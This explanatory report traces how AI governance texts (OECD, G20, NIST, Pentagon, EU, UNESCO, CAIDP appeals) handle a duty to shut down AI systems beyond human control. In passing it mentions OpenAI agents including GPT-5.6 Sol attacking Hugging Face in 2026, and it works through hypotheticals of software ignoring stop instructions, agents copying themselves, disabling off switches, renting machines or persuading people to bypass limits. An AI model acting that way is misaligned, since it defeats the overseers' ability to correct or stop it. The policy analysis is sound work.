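The principles soon gained support beyond the OECD. On 9 June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed them, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Later that month the G20's leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which the OECD describes as "drawn from" its Recommendation.

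The G20 adopted the principles with the same omissions. Rotenberg had used Chinese social scoring as his main example of what the OECD should prohibit, and China's government could now support the international principles without ending the practice. The G20 text didn't add a termination duty either, so an institution in any of these countries could follow the principles while running a system that nobody could correct, as long as it judged the risk to be reasonable.

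## Did the OECD's 2024 revision adopt the duty to terminate?

When the OECD Council adopted the AI Principles in 2019, it asked for a report on them within five years. That report led to a revision on 3 May 2024, which added a clause about stopping AI systems. The clause recommends having the means to stop a system but doesn't oblige anyone to use them, so the revision did not adopt the duty to terminate.

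### The new clause

The clause is in principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. For systems that might cause "undue harm" or that show "undesired behaviour", the OECD recommends mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that they can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

If hospital software recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a nurse can override it by giving the right dose, an engineer can repair the fault, or the hospital can decommission the software. The words "and/or" allow any one of these responses or a combination of them.

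The clause covers a wide range of situations. It applies when there is a risk of undue harm, before anyone is hurt, and also covers undesired behaviour that is harmless. But the OECD didn't define "undue" or "undesired", or specify whose wishes matter. For example, a bank may be happy with lending software whose refusals seem arbitrary to its customers.

In a background note published with the Recommendation, the OECD adds that the overriding, repair or decommissioning should happen "by human interaction", words that do not appear in principle 1.4 itself. The principle would therefore allow a company to have one AI system monitor another and shut it down, as Japan's 2017 draft guidelines would also have done, but the note would require a person to be involved. The note is good evidence of what the OECD had in mind, though the OECD warns in the same document that such additional material does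 not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries.

The OECD also made "retire/decommission" a separate phase of an AI system's lifecycle. In 2019 it had treated retirement only as a possible decision while the system was operating. The OECD considered the new definition clearer but the same in substance. The change could still matter in practice, because AI actors should manage risks in "each phase" of the lifecycle. A power company that retires the software balancing its grid should therefore plan for a possible blackout.

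### The clause under the four-part test

The new clause fails the four-part test for the termination duty. It names no responsible party, although the OECD calls on all AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles, which would include the companies that build and run a system. "Should" is enough to create a duty under the test, but the clause creates only a duty to have mechanisms, and "as appropriate" lets a company argue that its system doesn't need any. A risk of harm or undesired behaviour triggers the clause, whether or not anyone has lost control. Decommissioning is one of three options, and the OECD did not say who decides when it is needed.

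The clause therefore requires only a means of stopping a system. That is still valuable, because the OECD has made explicit a duty that the Public Voice coalition only implied. The word "safely" also addresses the danger of an abrupt shutdown, which the coalition overlooked.

The OECD did not require the mechanism to work independently of the system, so a "stop" command that the software itself has to carry out might seem to satisfy the clause. But a company that took the word "ensure" seriously would want a switch that the software can't affect.

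### A trading system that still obeys

Suppose an investment firm's trading software begins to buy and sell the same shares hundreds of times a day, at a small loss, and nobody can explain why. The software still follows every instruction, including when traders lower its spending limit or tell it to stop.

The firm can control this software, so the termination duty doesn't apply. The OECD's clause does apply, because the software's behaviour is undesired. Under that clause, the firm should be able to override, repair or decommission the software. It can do all three, so it can comply without doing any of them. If the odd trades threatened other people, the firm might breach the separate recommendation that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". A small loss of the firm's own money is hardly a reason to make it shut the software down.

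Now suppose the trades return to normal and make a profit, but the software stops accepting instructions. Staff can still disconnect it from the stock exchange. The termination duty, on its most workable reading, requires the firm to do so. Ignoring instructions is surely undesired behaviour under the OECD's clause, so the firm needs a way to intervene, and it has one because staff can disconnect the software. But the clause allows the firm to leave the software running, which it will probably want to do as long as the profits continue.

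| Situation | Termination duty | OECD's 2024 clause |
|---|---|---|
| The software trades oddly but obeys | Doesn't apply | The firm needs a way to intervene but may keep the software running |
| It trades normally but ignores instructions | The firm must shut it down | The firm needs a way to intervene but may keep the software running |
| It trades normally and obeys, but the firm has no independent off switch | Doesn't apply yet, though the firm has breached the implied duty to keep one | The firm should install a reliable way to intervene, if appropriate |

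In the last case, the OECD's clause is more useful than the termination duty because it gives the firm a reason to install a switch before anything goes wrong. It is weaker than the duty in the middle case, which is the one the coalition wrote its principle for.

### Where the clause came from

The OECD (2024) explained the clause in its report to the Council, dated nine days before the revision. Its assessment of principle 1.4 begins with measures governments had already taken. Canada required federal bodies to publish an impact assessment before launching systems that make or support administrative decisions, Türkiye was working on a national data inventory, and six countries had passed or amended laws on self-driving cars. None of these measures, as the OECD describes them, concerns shutting a system down.

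The OECD gives a different reason for the clause, citing discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It calls this a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it expected the subject to return at summits in Korea and France. The OECD therefore started from the same concern as the coalition, but its clause doesn't mention control.

The OECD did not explain this choice. One possible reason is that harm and misbehaviour are easier to recognise than a loss of control, which experts define in very different ways. The OECD may also have wanted to avoid a subject that sounded speculative. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the revision, claims that the principles address tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". That is hard to reconcile with the reason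 given in the report, because many people in 2024 would have called a loss of control hypothetical. The post carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the writers' own, so the report is better evidence of why the OECD added the clause.

In the report, the OECD came close to recommending more than a stop capability. It saw merit in "explicitly calling out the need" for mechanisms to protect reliable information, "and to retire AI systems" that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour. This could mean a need to retire such systems, which would have been a duty to discontinue them, or a need for mechanisms to retire them. The second reading fits the report's summary, which mentions only "mechanisms to address potential harm or undesired behavior".

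The adopted clause also contains two qualifications missing from the report's description of the mechanisms: "safely", which calls for care about the effects of a shutdown, and "as appropriate", which makes the clause easier to avoid.

Individual governments don't seem to have pressed for the clause in the survey that the OECD sent their delegates in December 2023. In its written summary of the answers, the OECD names cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, and bias, discrimination and safety were also prominent. Three governments added other dangers, including threats to social cohesion and to democratic processes. The summary doesn't mention loss of control. But the chart of risks is based on only seven respondents, so the survey is a poor guide to what OECD members thought.

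### Was the coalition behind it?

The OECD's report has more than 50 references, none of them to CSISAC, CAIDP or the Universal Guidelines. It names two American civil-society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, but only as members of the Partnership on AI, a collaboration with technology companies. It also says that some members of the expert group that prepared the 2019 text, and of the OECD's present network of more than 400 AI experts, came from civil society. Some of those people may have argued for the clause, but the report doesn't identify anyone who did.

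The case for the coalition's influence is weak by the criteria used for the 2019 text. The clause shares no distinctive wording with the termination duty. The coalition wrote about systems beyond human control five years before the British summit, but so much happened in between that the timing provides almost no evidence of influence. The OECD also names the summit as the occasion for the clause.

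A more likely source for the wording is the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. This voluntary guide for organisations includes measures for deactivating AI systems that don't perform as intended. The OECD knew the framework, since its report cites it as an example of the simpler lifecycle definition that the OECD then adopted, and again when recommending that privacy be added to the heading of principle 1.2.

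The OECD's documents do not cite the NIST framework for the new clause, so the evidence that it was a source is circumstantial. The summit could have given the OECD a reason to add the clause, and the NIST framework could have provided a model for it. Both could be true. Influence also ran the other way, since the OECD notes that NIST based its framework partly on the OECD AI Principles. Even so, the NIST framework is a more likely source than the Universal Guidelines, because the OECD was demonstrably using it while preparing the revision.

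### The end of "human determination"

The revision also replaced the phrase that the coalition had probably contributed in 2019, changing "capacity for human determination" in principle 1.2 to "capacity for human agency and oversight". *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), which compares the two versions, lists this change among the substantial amendments to that principle.

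The OECD gave no reason for the change. In the report, it warns that people may use AI systems for purposes their designers did not intend, or misuse them deliberately or by accident. It then recommends safeguards "including the capacity for human agency and oversight", without mentioning that this phrase would replace the earlier one. The list of updates in the background note also omits the change. The OECD may have wanted its vocabulary to match new legislation. It wanted different countries' rules to work together, and it notes in the report that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems used in recruitment and employment.

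The new wording is probably weaker for someone refused a loan. "Determination" at least suggested that a person could decide her case. A bank could now claim to provide oversight through a manager who reads a monthly summary of refusals and never looks at an individual application.

The new phrase is somewhat more relevant to stopping a system, because someone who oversees a system might be expected to intervene when it goes wrong. But as Manheim and Homewood use the word "oversight", people can have oversight of a system without being able to control it. The OECD defined neither "agency" nor "oversight", so the new clause in principle 1.4 is a firmer basis for requiring an off switch.

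The coalition's other plausible contribution, the pairing of "factors" and "logic" in the transparency principle, remains in a weaker form. The OECD now refers to "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic", and recommends providing this information only "where feasible and useful".

### CAIDP's objections

CAIDP, the guidelines' main promoter by then, criticised the revision on the day the OECD adopted it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), a paper on AI systems that can't do what their makers claim, summarises a CAIDP post of 3 May as objecting that the OECD had weakened its language on people's right to contest adverse decisions and on combating algorithmic bias. Two CAIDP submissions from 2024 list an M. Sharma as a co-author, so Sharma probably knew the organisation's views well.

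Sharma's summary reports no comment from CAIDP on the new clause about overriding and decommissioning, or on the loss of "human determination". It therefore gives no reason to think CAIDP saw the clause as a victory for the termination duty.

The objection about contesting decisions is largely justified. In 2019 the OECD wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. It now wants plain information provided to help people understand a result, but only where this is feasible and useful. People who want to challenge a result should still receive information that enables them to do so, but the OECD no longer says that it should be plain or what it should cover. A bank could send a rejected applicant a technical file that only a statistician would understand. Giardini and Fritz describe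 the opposite change, from understanding to challenging, but the wording of the two versions doesn't support them.

CAIDP's point about bias is less convincing. The OECD changed "bias" to "harmful bias" in its list of risks that AI actors should manage. It explained in the report that it meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. Some narrowing was reasonable, since a program that recommends breast screening mainly to women is statistically biased but doesn't treat men unfairly. The coalition had made nearly the same change in October 2018, when it replaced "bias" with "unfair bias" in its own fairness principle. The OECD also moved non-discrimination and equality to the front of its list of values.

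In its public announcement, the OECD (2024) presented the revision as a response to general-purpose and generative AI that addressed privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information more directly. These aims explain the decommissioning clause reasonably well, but not why the revision no longer promises plain information to someone challenging a decision. In the report, the OECD described its changes to the transparency principle simply as "clarifications".

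### When should a company decommission?

Neither the revised Recommendation nor the report to the Council sets a threshold for decommissioning an AI system. A trading firm, for example, would have to decide for itself how large a loss, or how strange a pattern of trades, justified switching off its software.

Governments had already complained about this lack of detail. In the OECD survey, those that had trouble with the principles found it hardest to put them into practice. They asked for more guidance, including on due diligence, the process by which a company looks for harm its business might cause and acts to prevent it. The revised Recommendation provides a basis for this guidance, because it now calls on AI actors to "adopt responsible business conduct" and instructs the OECD's digital policy committee to develop practical advice.

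Due diligence guidance could specify details that principle 1.4 lacks, such as who in a company may order a shutdown, how quickly it must happen and what level of risk requires it. But guidance that followed the Recommendation closely would base the decision on harm, so a company would have a duty to discontinue a system that was too dangerous. To include the termination duty, the guidance would also have to cover a system that nobody can correct but that has so far caused no harm.

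Changing the principle itself could take longer. The OECD committee must report to the Council on the revised Recommendation by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that.

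## How has civil society used the guidelines outside the OECD?

EPIC and CAIDP have also presented the Universal Guidelines to a US research agency, the World Economic Forum, the US consumer protection regulator and the United Nations. They quoted the termination duty in some of these appeals, but there is no known case in which they argued that a particular institution had lost control of its AI system and so had to shut it down.

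### The first appeals

In October 2018 EPIC asked the National Science Foundation to "formally adopt" the guidelines and incorporate them in the federal plan for AI research. EPIC reproduced all twelve principles and then discussed the guidelines under the plan's seven strategies. It raised fairness under four strategies and termination under two, those on safety and the workforce. It did not raise the identification obligation or the two prohibitions under any strategy.

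However, EPIC interpreted the duty very broadly. In the safety passage, it extended the duty to "decision-support systems", which only advise the person who decides. A judge can ignore a risk score, so people seem unlikely to lose control of such a system unless judges follow the scores out of habit. As with biased hiring software, EPIC seems to have treated the duty as a general reason to stop using bad systems.

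The government published EPIC's comments with the other responses, under a disclaimer that the responses did not represent its views. The foundation is not known to have adopted the guidelines.

The coalition next appealed to the World Economic Forum, whose annual meeting in Davos brings together business and political leaders. EPIC's *Public Voice Urges World Economic Forum to Adopt Universal Guidelines for AI* (2019) gives five aims for the guidelines, almost the same as those EPIC listed four months later when the OECD adopted its principles. The aims do not include termination, and the only one about safety deals with national security uses of AI. EPIC reported no reply from the Forum.

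### The complaint about OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete algorithms. CAIDP (2023) cites two settlements, neither of which depended on a loss of human control. In 2021 the developer of a photo app that had allegedly deceived users about facial recognition had to delete the models it had built. In 2022 a company that had improperly collected children's data had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

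The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test doesn't depend on whether a company can control its software, so the termination duty is an awkward basis for a complaint to the FTC.

Rotenberg had already used this route in November 2019, when he led EPIC. He asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, and to seek an injunction. An injunction might have stopped the software, but on the grounds of unfairness or deception. CAIDP lists the complaint but gives no outcome.

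CAIDP's complaint about OpenAI, filed on 30 March 2023, is the most prominent use of the guidelines in a legal proceeding. The complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), asked the FTC to investigate the company and prevent further commercial releases of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had launched that month. According to Futurum Group's *CAIDP Files Complaint with FTC Against OpenAI’s GPT-4*, CAIDP also wanted independent assessments of GPT products before any future deployment.

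The complaint has eight grounds: bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had published a long account of GPT-4's risks. OpenAI had acknowledged, for example, that the model could reinforce demeaning stereotypes and tended to make up facts. CAIDP argued that the company knew this when it released the product.

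CAIDP quoted five of the twelve principles, on transparency, fairness, assessment, accuracy and termination. It included the termination duty but left out better-known principles such as the right to human determination. However, it misnumbered the duty as the tenth guideline and did not apply it to GPT-4. It did not claim in any of the eight grounds that OpenAI had lost control of the model.

CAIDP raised loss of control only as background to its claim about public safety. It quoted OpenAI's warning that more powerful models often develop new capabilities, including the ability to "accrue power and resources". It also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought people would inevitably lose control over their future if developers kept building AI around objectives fixed in advance. Both warnings are about where AI development might lead, and neither is evidence that OpenAI was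 unable to correct or withdraw GPT-4 in March 2023. CAIDP also conceded that existential risk was outside the FTC's authority.

In a letter ten days before the complaint, Merve Hickok and Rotenberg had emphasized control more. They wanted the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that people could assert themselves over the technology "before we lose control". This is closer to the coalition's draft of 9 October 2018 than to the published duty, because the draft required institutions to act when they could foresee a loss of control.

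The remedy doesn't match the termination duty either. A ban on further releases would have let OpenAI keep running the version already on sale, whereas the duty would have required it to take that version out of service. CAIDP's demand fits the assessment obligation better, which allows deployment only after an adequate evaluation. But CAIDP went further than the guidelines when it objected that nobody independent had assessed GPT-4 before its release. The guidelines don't require an independent evaluator, and OpenAI had done its own evaluation.

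The timing made the complaint look like part of a wider campaign. Fortune (2023) reported that CAIDP filed it one day after a much-publicised open letter calling for a six-month moratorium, though CAIDP had announced its plans about ten days earlier. Rotenberg signed the letter. In the complaint, CAIDP described the letter as a call to suspend the deployment of models like GPT-4, but in the passage it quoted, the signatories ask laboratories to pause training more powerful ones.

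CAIDP tried to give the guidelines legal weight by arguing that they were "established public policies", which the FTC may consider when it decides whether a practice is unfair. It made the same argument for the OECD AI Principles, where it is much stronger because the US government had endorsed them. The Universal Guidelines had hundreds of signatures, but CAIDP named no government that had adopted them. Even if the FTC had accepted the argument, that would not have settled the case, because the statute forbids it to use public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, as CAIDP's own footnote shows. EPIC (2024) made a similar argument about public policy in a separate complaint about OpenAI, but the standards it cited included an executive order, which, unlike the Universal Guidelines, came from the government.

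CAIDP got some of what it wanted in July 2023, when the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP had complained publicly that the agency had not acknowledged its filing, and had submitted new evidence shortly before the reports. It said that the FTC's questions closely matched its own concerns about consumer harm. That is some evidence of influence, but it is CAIDP's own interpretation, and ChatGPT was so prominent by then that the FTC might have investigated anyway.

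The investigation did not lead to the halt CAIDP had requested. In November 2023 CAIDP sent the FTC a further 37 pages urging it to order safeguards for ChatGPT. CAIDP's account of the case lists no order after that. OpenAI has continued to release GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face three years later.

### The fifth anniversary

While it waited for the FTC, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) held a conference in Washington on 5 October 2023 to mark the guidelines' fifth anniversary. In the synopsis, CAIDP claimed that national laws and international frameworks had adopted "many of the principles" and promised an assessment of progress and a review of implementation.

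CAIDP did not specify in the synopsis which principles it meant or name any law that contained them, and no known published review covers all twelve. The claim is reasonable if it means only that similar rules existed by 2023. The OECD's text had counterparts to the principles on transparency, public safety and cybersecurity. CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* notes that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, opposed social scoring in 2021. But similar rules could have come from other sources, such as the privacy laws behind the coalition's own transparency principle. CAIDP gave no example of a government that had adopted the termination duty.

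When CAIDP reopened the guidelines for signature that autumn, it counted signatories from 41 countries. At least 16 of the new signatories gave CAIDP as their affiliation, so some of the new support came from its own staff, researchers and students.

### Statements to the UN and the G7

CAIDP has written to UN bodies repeatedly. The table is based on CAIDP's UN page and the summary it published with its September 2025 General Assembly statement.

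| Statement | What CAIDP asked for | Relation to the termination duty |
|---|---|---|
| High Commissioner for Human Rights, 2022 | Countries should report on how AI affects civil and political rights | Not part of the request |
| AI Advisory Board, 2023 | Five steps, including support for the Universal Guidelines | Covered only as one of the twelve principles |
| General Assembly, 2024 | A ban on weapons that can kill without human control | Concerns human control, but bans the weapons in advance |
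| Member states, 2025 | Impact assessments, red lines, and implementation of UNESCO's Recommendation and the Universal Guidelines | Covered only as one of the twelve principles |
| General Assembly, September 2025 | Red lines for AI systems that undermine human rights, and termination of those in use | Same remedy, different trigger |

The last request is worded most like the termination duty. Suppose a police force uses facial recognition to identify people at peaceful protests, and the software works as they intend. If this undermines human rights, CAIDP's proposal would require the force to stop using it, but the termination duty would not, because the police are in full control of the software. The proposal is therefore a duty to discontinue, like EPIC's broad reading of the termination duty in 2018.

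In June 2025, CAIDP sent the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, a "Statement on AI Policy for Democratic Nations". The title does not mention the duty to terminate. No known CAIDP statement applies the duty to the incidents of summer 2026. This is weak evidence that CAIDP was silent, because when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its public list of statements had no entry later than October 2025.

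The record is thin and consists mostly of the two organisations' own accounts. It suggests that the groups that wrote the guidelines kept the termination duty and occasionally quoted it, but argued at length for fairness, transparency, independent assessment and bans on particular uses. One likely reason is that they could point to victims of other harms, such as women rejected by biased hiring software, whereas few publicly documented systems had escaped human control. A government that received these appeals would have learned little about when to require a shutdown.

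### Red lines

CAIDP's request for red lines in September 2025 coincided with a larger campaign. On 22 September, more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent individuals launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain uses and behaviours. Red lines on use restrict people, for example by forbidding mass surveillance in public spaces, while red lines on behaviour require systems to be designed never to do certain things, even if told to.

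Suppose a retailer wants to use an AI agent to run its online shop, and governments have agreed on a red line against AI systems copying themselves without permission. The developer would have to show that the agent won't do this before releasing it. The termination duty requires no such proof and applies only once the agent is running and staff have lost control of it.

The red line protects better against self-copying, because by the time staff notice they have lost control, copies may be running on machines the retailer can't reach. The post similarly argues that fines and liability come too late to prevent an irreversible loss of control.

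But a red line covers only the behaviour it describes. If the agent began to refund every order and ignored instructions to stop, it might not cross any agreed line, though the termination duty would still apply. A prohibition also needs a rule for what to do when a system already in use breaks it. CAIDP's phrase about terminating systems in use is such a rule for violations of human rights.

Red lines on behaviour are also much harder to satisfy. The post acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within the limits, and concludes that the developers should redesign those systems. If applied strictly, this requirement could keep many existing products off the market, which gives companies and governments a strong reason to resist it. The termination duty demands less at first, although it implies that an institution must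 keep a working means of stopping its system.

Some proposed red lines would help institutions do that. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed December 2025 meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries. Participants discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them, and to large financial or cloud computing services. These limits would make it harder for an agent to disable its off switch or rent machines for copies of itself. Participants also warned that a capable model might get around them by persuading people to act for it.

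The meeting also produced a proposal for "capability-based stop-gaps", which would automatically impose stricter limits when a model reached a certain level of ability, and might justify stopping development. Like the coalition's draft of 9 October 2018, the stop-gaps are meant to take effect before anyone loses control. An outside inspector could check them more easily because they would depend on a measured ability rather than an institution's own prediction. But the participants had not defined the thresholds, and some doubted that anyone could set one that wasn't arbitrary, because AI systems already help improve other AI systems and do so gradually.

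## Do other governmental principles contain the duty?

Governments and intergovernmental bodies have written a good deal about stopping AI systems in non-binding texts. Most of these texts call for a way to switch a system off. A few call for stopping a system because it does harm or breaks a rule. None of the leading texts requires an institution to terminate a system because people have lost control of it, and none is known to credit the Universal Guidelines.

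### The commissioners' declaration

The world's data protection commissioners issued their own text on AI in Brussels on 23 October 2018, the day the Public Voice coalition released the guidelines there. The commissioners had discussed AI ethics for two days in a session open only to accredited members and observers, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (2019). The coalition had a well-placed supporter in Giovanni Buttarelli, who endorsed the guidelines that week and led one of the three authorities that wrote the commissioners' text.

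The *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), issued by the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, does not contain the termination duty. It does call for AI to come with "solutions to allow individuals to maintain control and understanding", and for people to receive enough information about a system's purpose and effects to "enable overall human control".

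The first phrase is about the people a system affects, and the second treats control as a result of good information. A woman who learns that an insurer uses AI to set her premium may object to the use of her data, but if she succeeds, the software keeps running for everyone else. The commissioners did not address what the insurer should do if its own staff could no longer correct the software. They recognised a need for "boundaries on certain uses" but did not specify which uses.

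They were stricter than the coalition in wanting systems and data to stay within their original purposes, a limit the coalition had dropped from its draft two weeks earlier. They also called for audits and continuous monitoring, which would help an institution notice that it was losing control.

The commissioners did not mention the guidelines, which is unsurprising because the two texts came out on the same day. But they opened the declaration to public consultation and set up a permanent working group to develop it, so the coalition had a later chance to argue for the twelfth principle.

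### A stop button on a checklist

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines came with a checklist for organisations to assess themselves. One question was whether they had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. A follow-up question was whether this would abort the process entirely, abort part of it or hand control to a person.

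The group revised the checklist after a trial that had over 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) keeps the stop button but drops the follow-up. That is a pity, because the follow-up made an organisation think about how to stop. A hospital that can only cut the power to its drug-dosing software is much worse prepared than one that can hand the patients over to nurses in stages.

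A question on a voluntary checklist does not impose a duty. A company can answer "no" and carry on, and answering "yes" shows only that it has a stop button. Under the wording "when needed", the company decides when to press it. Aborting "an operation" is also narrower than ending a system. For example, a warehouse robot can abort one delivery and start the next without being shut down.

Two other items on the list are more useful. One describes a "human-in-command" approach, in which people can still decide whether, when and how to use a system. The other is a question about "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors and the procedures to trigger them. A company that took this question seriously would have to decide in advance what triggers the plan and who acts on it, details the coalition left out.

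The expert group wrote in its 2019 guidelines, in a passage that Clarke excerpts, that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance is required". This rule suits the many systems that people control to some degree, but it never requires that a system be shut down. A delivery company whose robots nobody can redirect could keep them on the road by testing them thoroughly. The termination duty would require the company to shut them down regardless of how much it had tested them.

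The group did state that if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off between, for example, a system's accuracy and people's privacy, the system's development and use should not proceed in that form. This is a duty to discontinue, but it applies regardless of how much control the company has over the system.

The EU guidelines omit the termination duty even though they are broader than the Universal Guidelines. Clarke scored each set of principles in his collection against a list of 50 that he had compiled. The EU guidelines reflected 37 of them and the Universal Guidelines only 14.

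### The ability to deactivate

The American texts developed separately, beginning in the military. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, spent 15 months preparing ethical principles for AI and delivered them in October 2019, so it must have started around July 2018, before the Universal Guidelines existed. In its report, *AI Principles*, the board says it consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers and arms control activists, and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also complains that many existing sets of AI principles had produced "more questions than answers" about the limits of AI's use.

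The U.S. Department of Defense adopted five AI principles in February 2020. The fifth, "governable", is the relevant one. According to the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the military will design AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that "there has to be a way" to do this.

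The board's version had called for "human or automated" deactivation, but the department left those words out. Shanahan attributed most of the differences from the board's text to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). A person may be too slow to stop software that acts in milliseconds. The adopted wording doesn't rule out an automatic cut-off, but it no longer calls for one.

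Engineers build the ability to deactivate a system before it goes into service, while the duty to deactivate it falls on whoever is running it when something goes wrong. An inspector can check the ability in a workshop by pressing the switch. To check whether the operators met their duty, the inspector has to look at what they did on a particular day and decide whether they should have stopped the system.

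The military has a good reason to prefer the ability to deactivate a system over a duty to do so. If a warship's missile defence software begins to mistake birds for missiles during an attack, the captain may rightly leave it on, because it is also tracking real missiles. A strict duty to deactivate it would leave the crew undefended. The captain would still have to show "appropriate levels of judgment and care" under another of the five principles, but this standard applies to how the captain decides and doesn't determine whether the software should be turned off.

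That reasoning is much weaker for non-combat systems, such as software that schedules truck repairs. The five principles cover both combat and non-combat functions, so the department could have required deactivation for non-combat systems without endangering anyone in battle.

The trigger also differs, because "unintended behavior" includes mistakes by a system that obeys every command and may not include a system that behaves as intended but no longer accepts commands. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* identifies "governable" as the only one of the five principles that addresses unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems. The principle is thus the department's main answer to a loss of control, though it doesn't use that term.

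The Defense Innovation Board writes in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* that adequate testing of many interacting AI systems "may in fact be impossible". It suggests automatically probing a running system with hypothetical cases to see whether its answers have drifted. A commander could use the results to decide when to switch the system off, though the board proposed the probes for record-keeping.

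### Correct it or retire it

In December 2020, President Trump's *Executive Order 13960* extended similar principles to the civilian parts of the US government. Agencies "shall" test their AI regularly, and mechanisms "should" exist to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use or with the order. This again calls for the ability to stop a system, but the change from "shall" to "should" within one paragraph makes it weaker than the testing requirement.

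Another part of the order has more force. It required agencies to list their AI applications, check them against the order, and plan either to bring each one into line or "to retire AI applications" that did not comply. An official had to approve the plans. This was more than advice, because an executive order is an instruction from the President to his own agencies, but the order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

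The rule names a responsible party and imposes a duty. It fails the rest of the four-part test because a breach of the order triggers the duty, and the agency may repair the application instead of retiring it.

A determined official could still come close to the termination duty by reading the order's principles together. The order lets agencies pursue AI only where they can assess and manage the risks. If a benefits office can no longer correct the software that calculates payments, it can hardly claim to be managing the risk, so the software doesn't comply and the office must regain control of it or retire it. This reading is sound, but it requires the official to judge that the risk has become unmanageable, and the loss of control is only evidence for that judgment.

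The timetable would also have been far too slow for an emergency. After completing its list, an agency had 120 days to make a plan and another 180 days to "strive to" carry it out, subject to its existing resources. Software that nobody could correct might have run for ten months while the agency still met the schedule. The order also excluded defence and national security systems, AI research, and AI in common commercial products such as word processors.

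Agencies were even slower in practice. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025) cites Stanford research that found a "spotty rollout" of Trump's earlier AI orders, which the Biden administration had kept in force.

### From the Pentagon to NIST

The three verbs in Trump's order reappear in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Organisations that use the framework should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. They should also assign responsibility for doing this and make sure that people understand this responsibility.

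NIST also calls for more than the ability to stop a system. When a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. The trigger is risk rather than loss of control.

Trump's order cites the Pentagon's principles by name and uses two of their verbs, "disengage" and "deactivate". NIST then used all three of the order's verbs in the same sequence. The NIST framework is also the most likely model for the OECD's 2024 clause on decommissioning, so that clause may derive from a principle for military systems.

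The coalition has no documented role in this history. The department credits the Defense Innovation Board, and the board says it chose the word "traceable" for another of its principles to match the OECD's. The board and EPIC both used Amazon's biased recruitment software as an example, but both took it from the same Reuters story, so the overlap doesn't show that they were in contact.

The United States brought the Pentagon's wording to other countries in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the February 2023 version, states were to design military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that showed unintended behaviour. Under the November version, they were to have safeguards such as an ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".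 Because deactivation was now only an example, a state could satisfy the declaration with some other safeguard, such as a way to take over the controls.

### UNESCO and China

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. One of its principles is headed "Human oversight and determination", which resembles the coalition's second right. But "human determination" had already been in the OECD AI Principles for two years, so UNESCO could have taken the phrase from there, and it does not credit the coalition.

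Under that principle, people may cede control to AI in limited contexts, as long as they decide to do so themselves and remain responsible for the results. As a rule, they should not leave life and death decisions to AI. The principle deals with how people give control away. It includes no instruction for a city that deliberately hands its traffic lights to AI and then finds that it can't take them back. UNESCO mentions termination only as the last stage in a system's life, much as the OECD mentioned retirement in 2019.

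China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a government expert committee issued in September 2021, state that people should have the right at any time to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend a system's operation, and that AI should always remain under human control.

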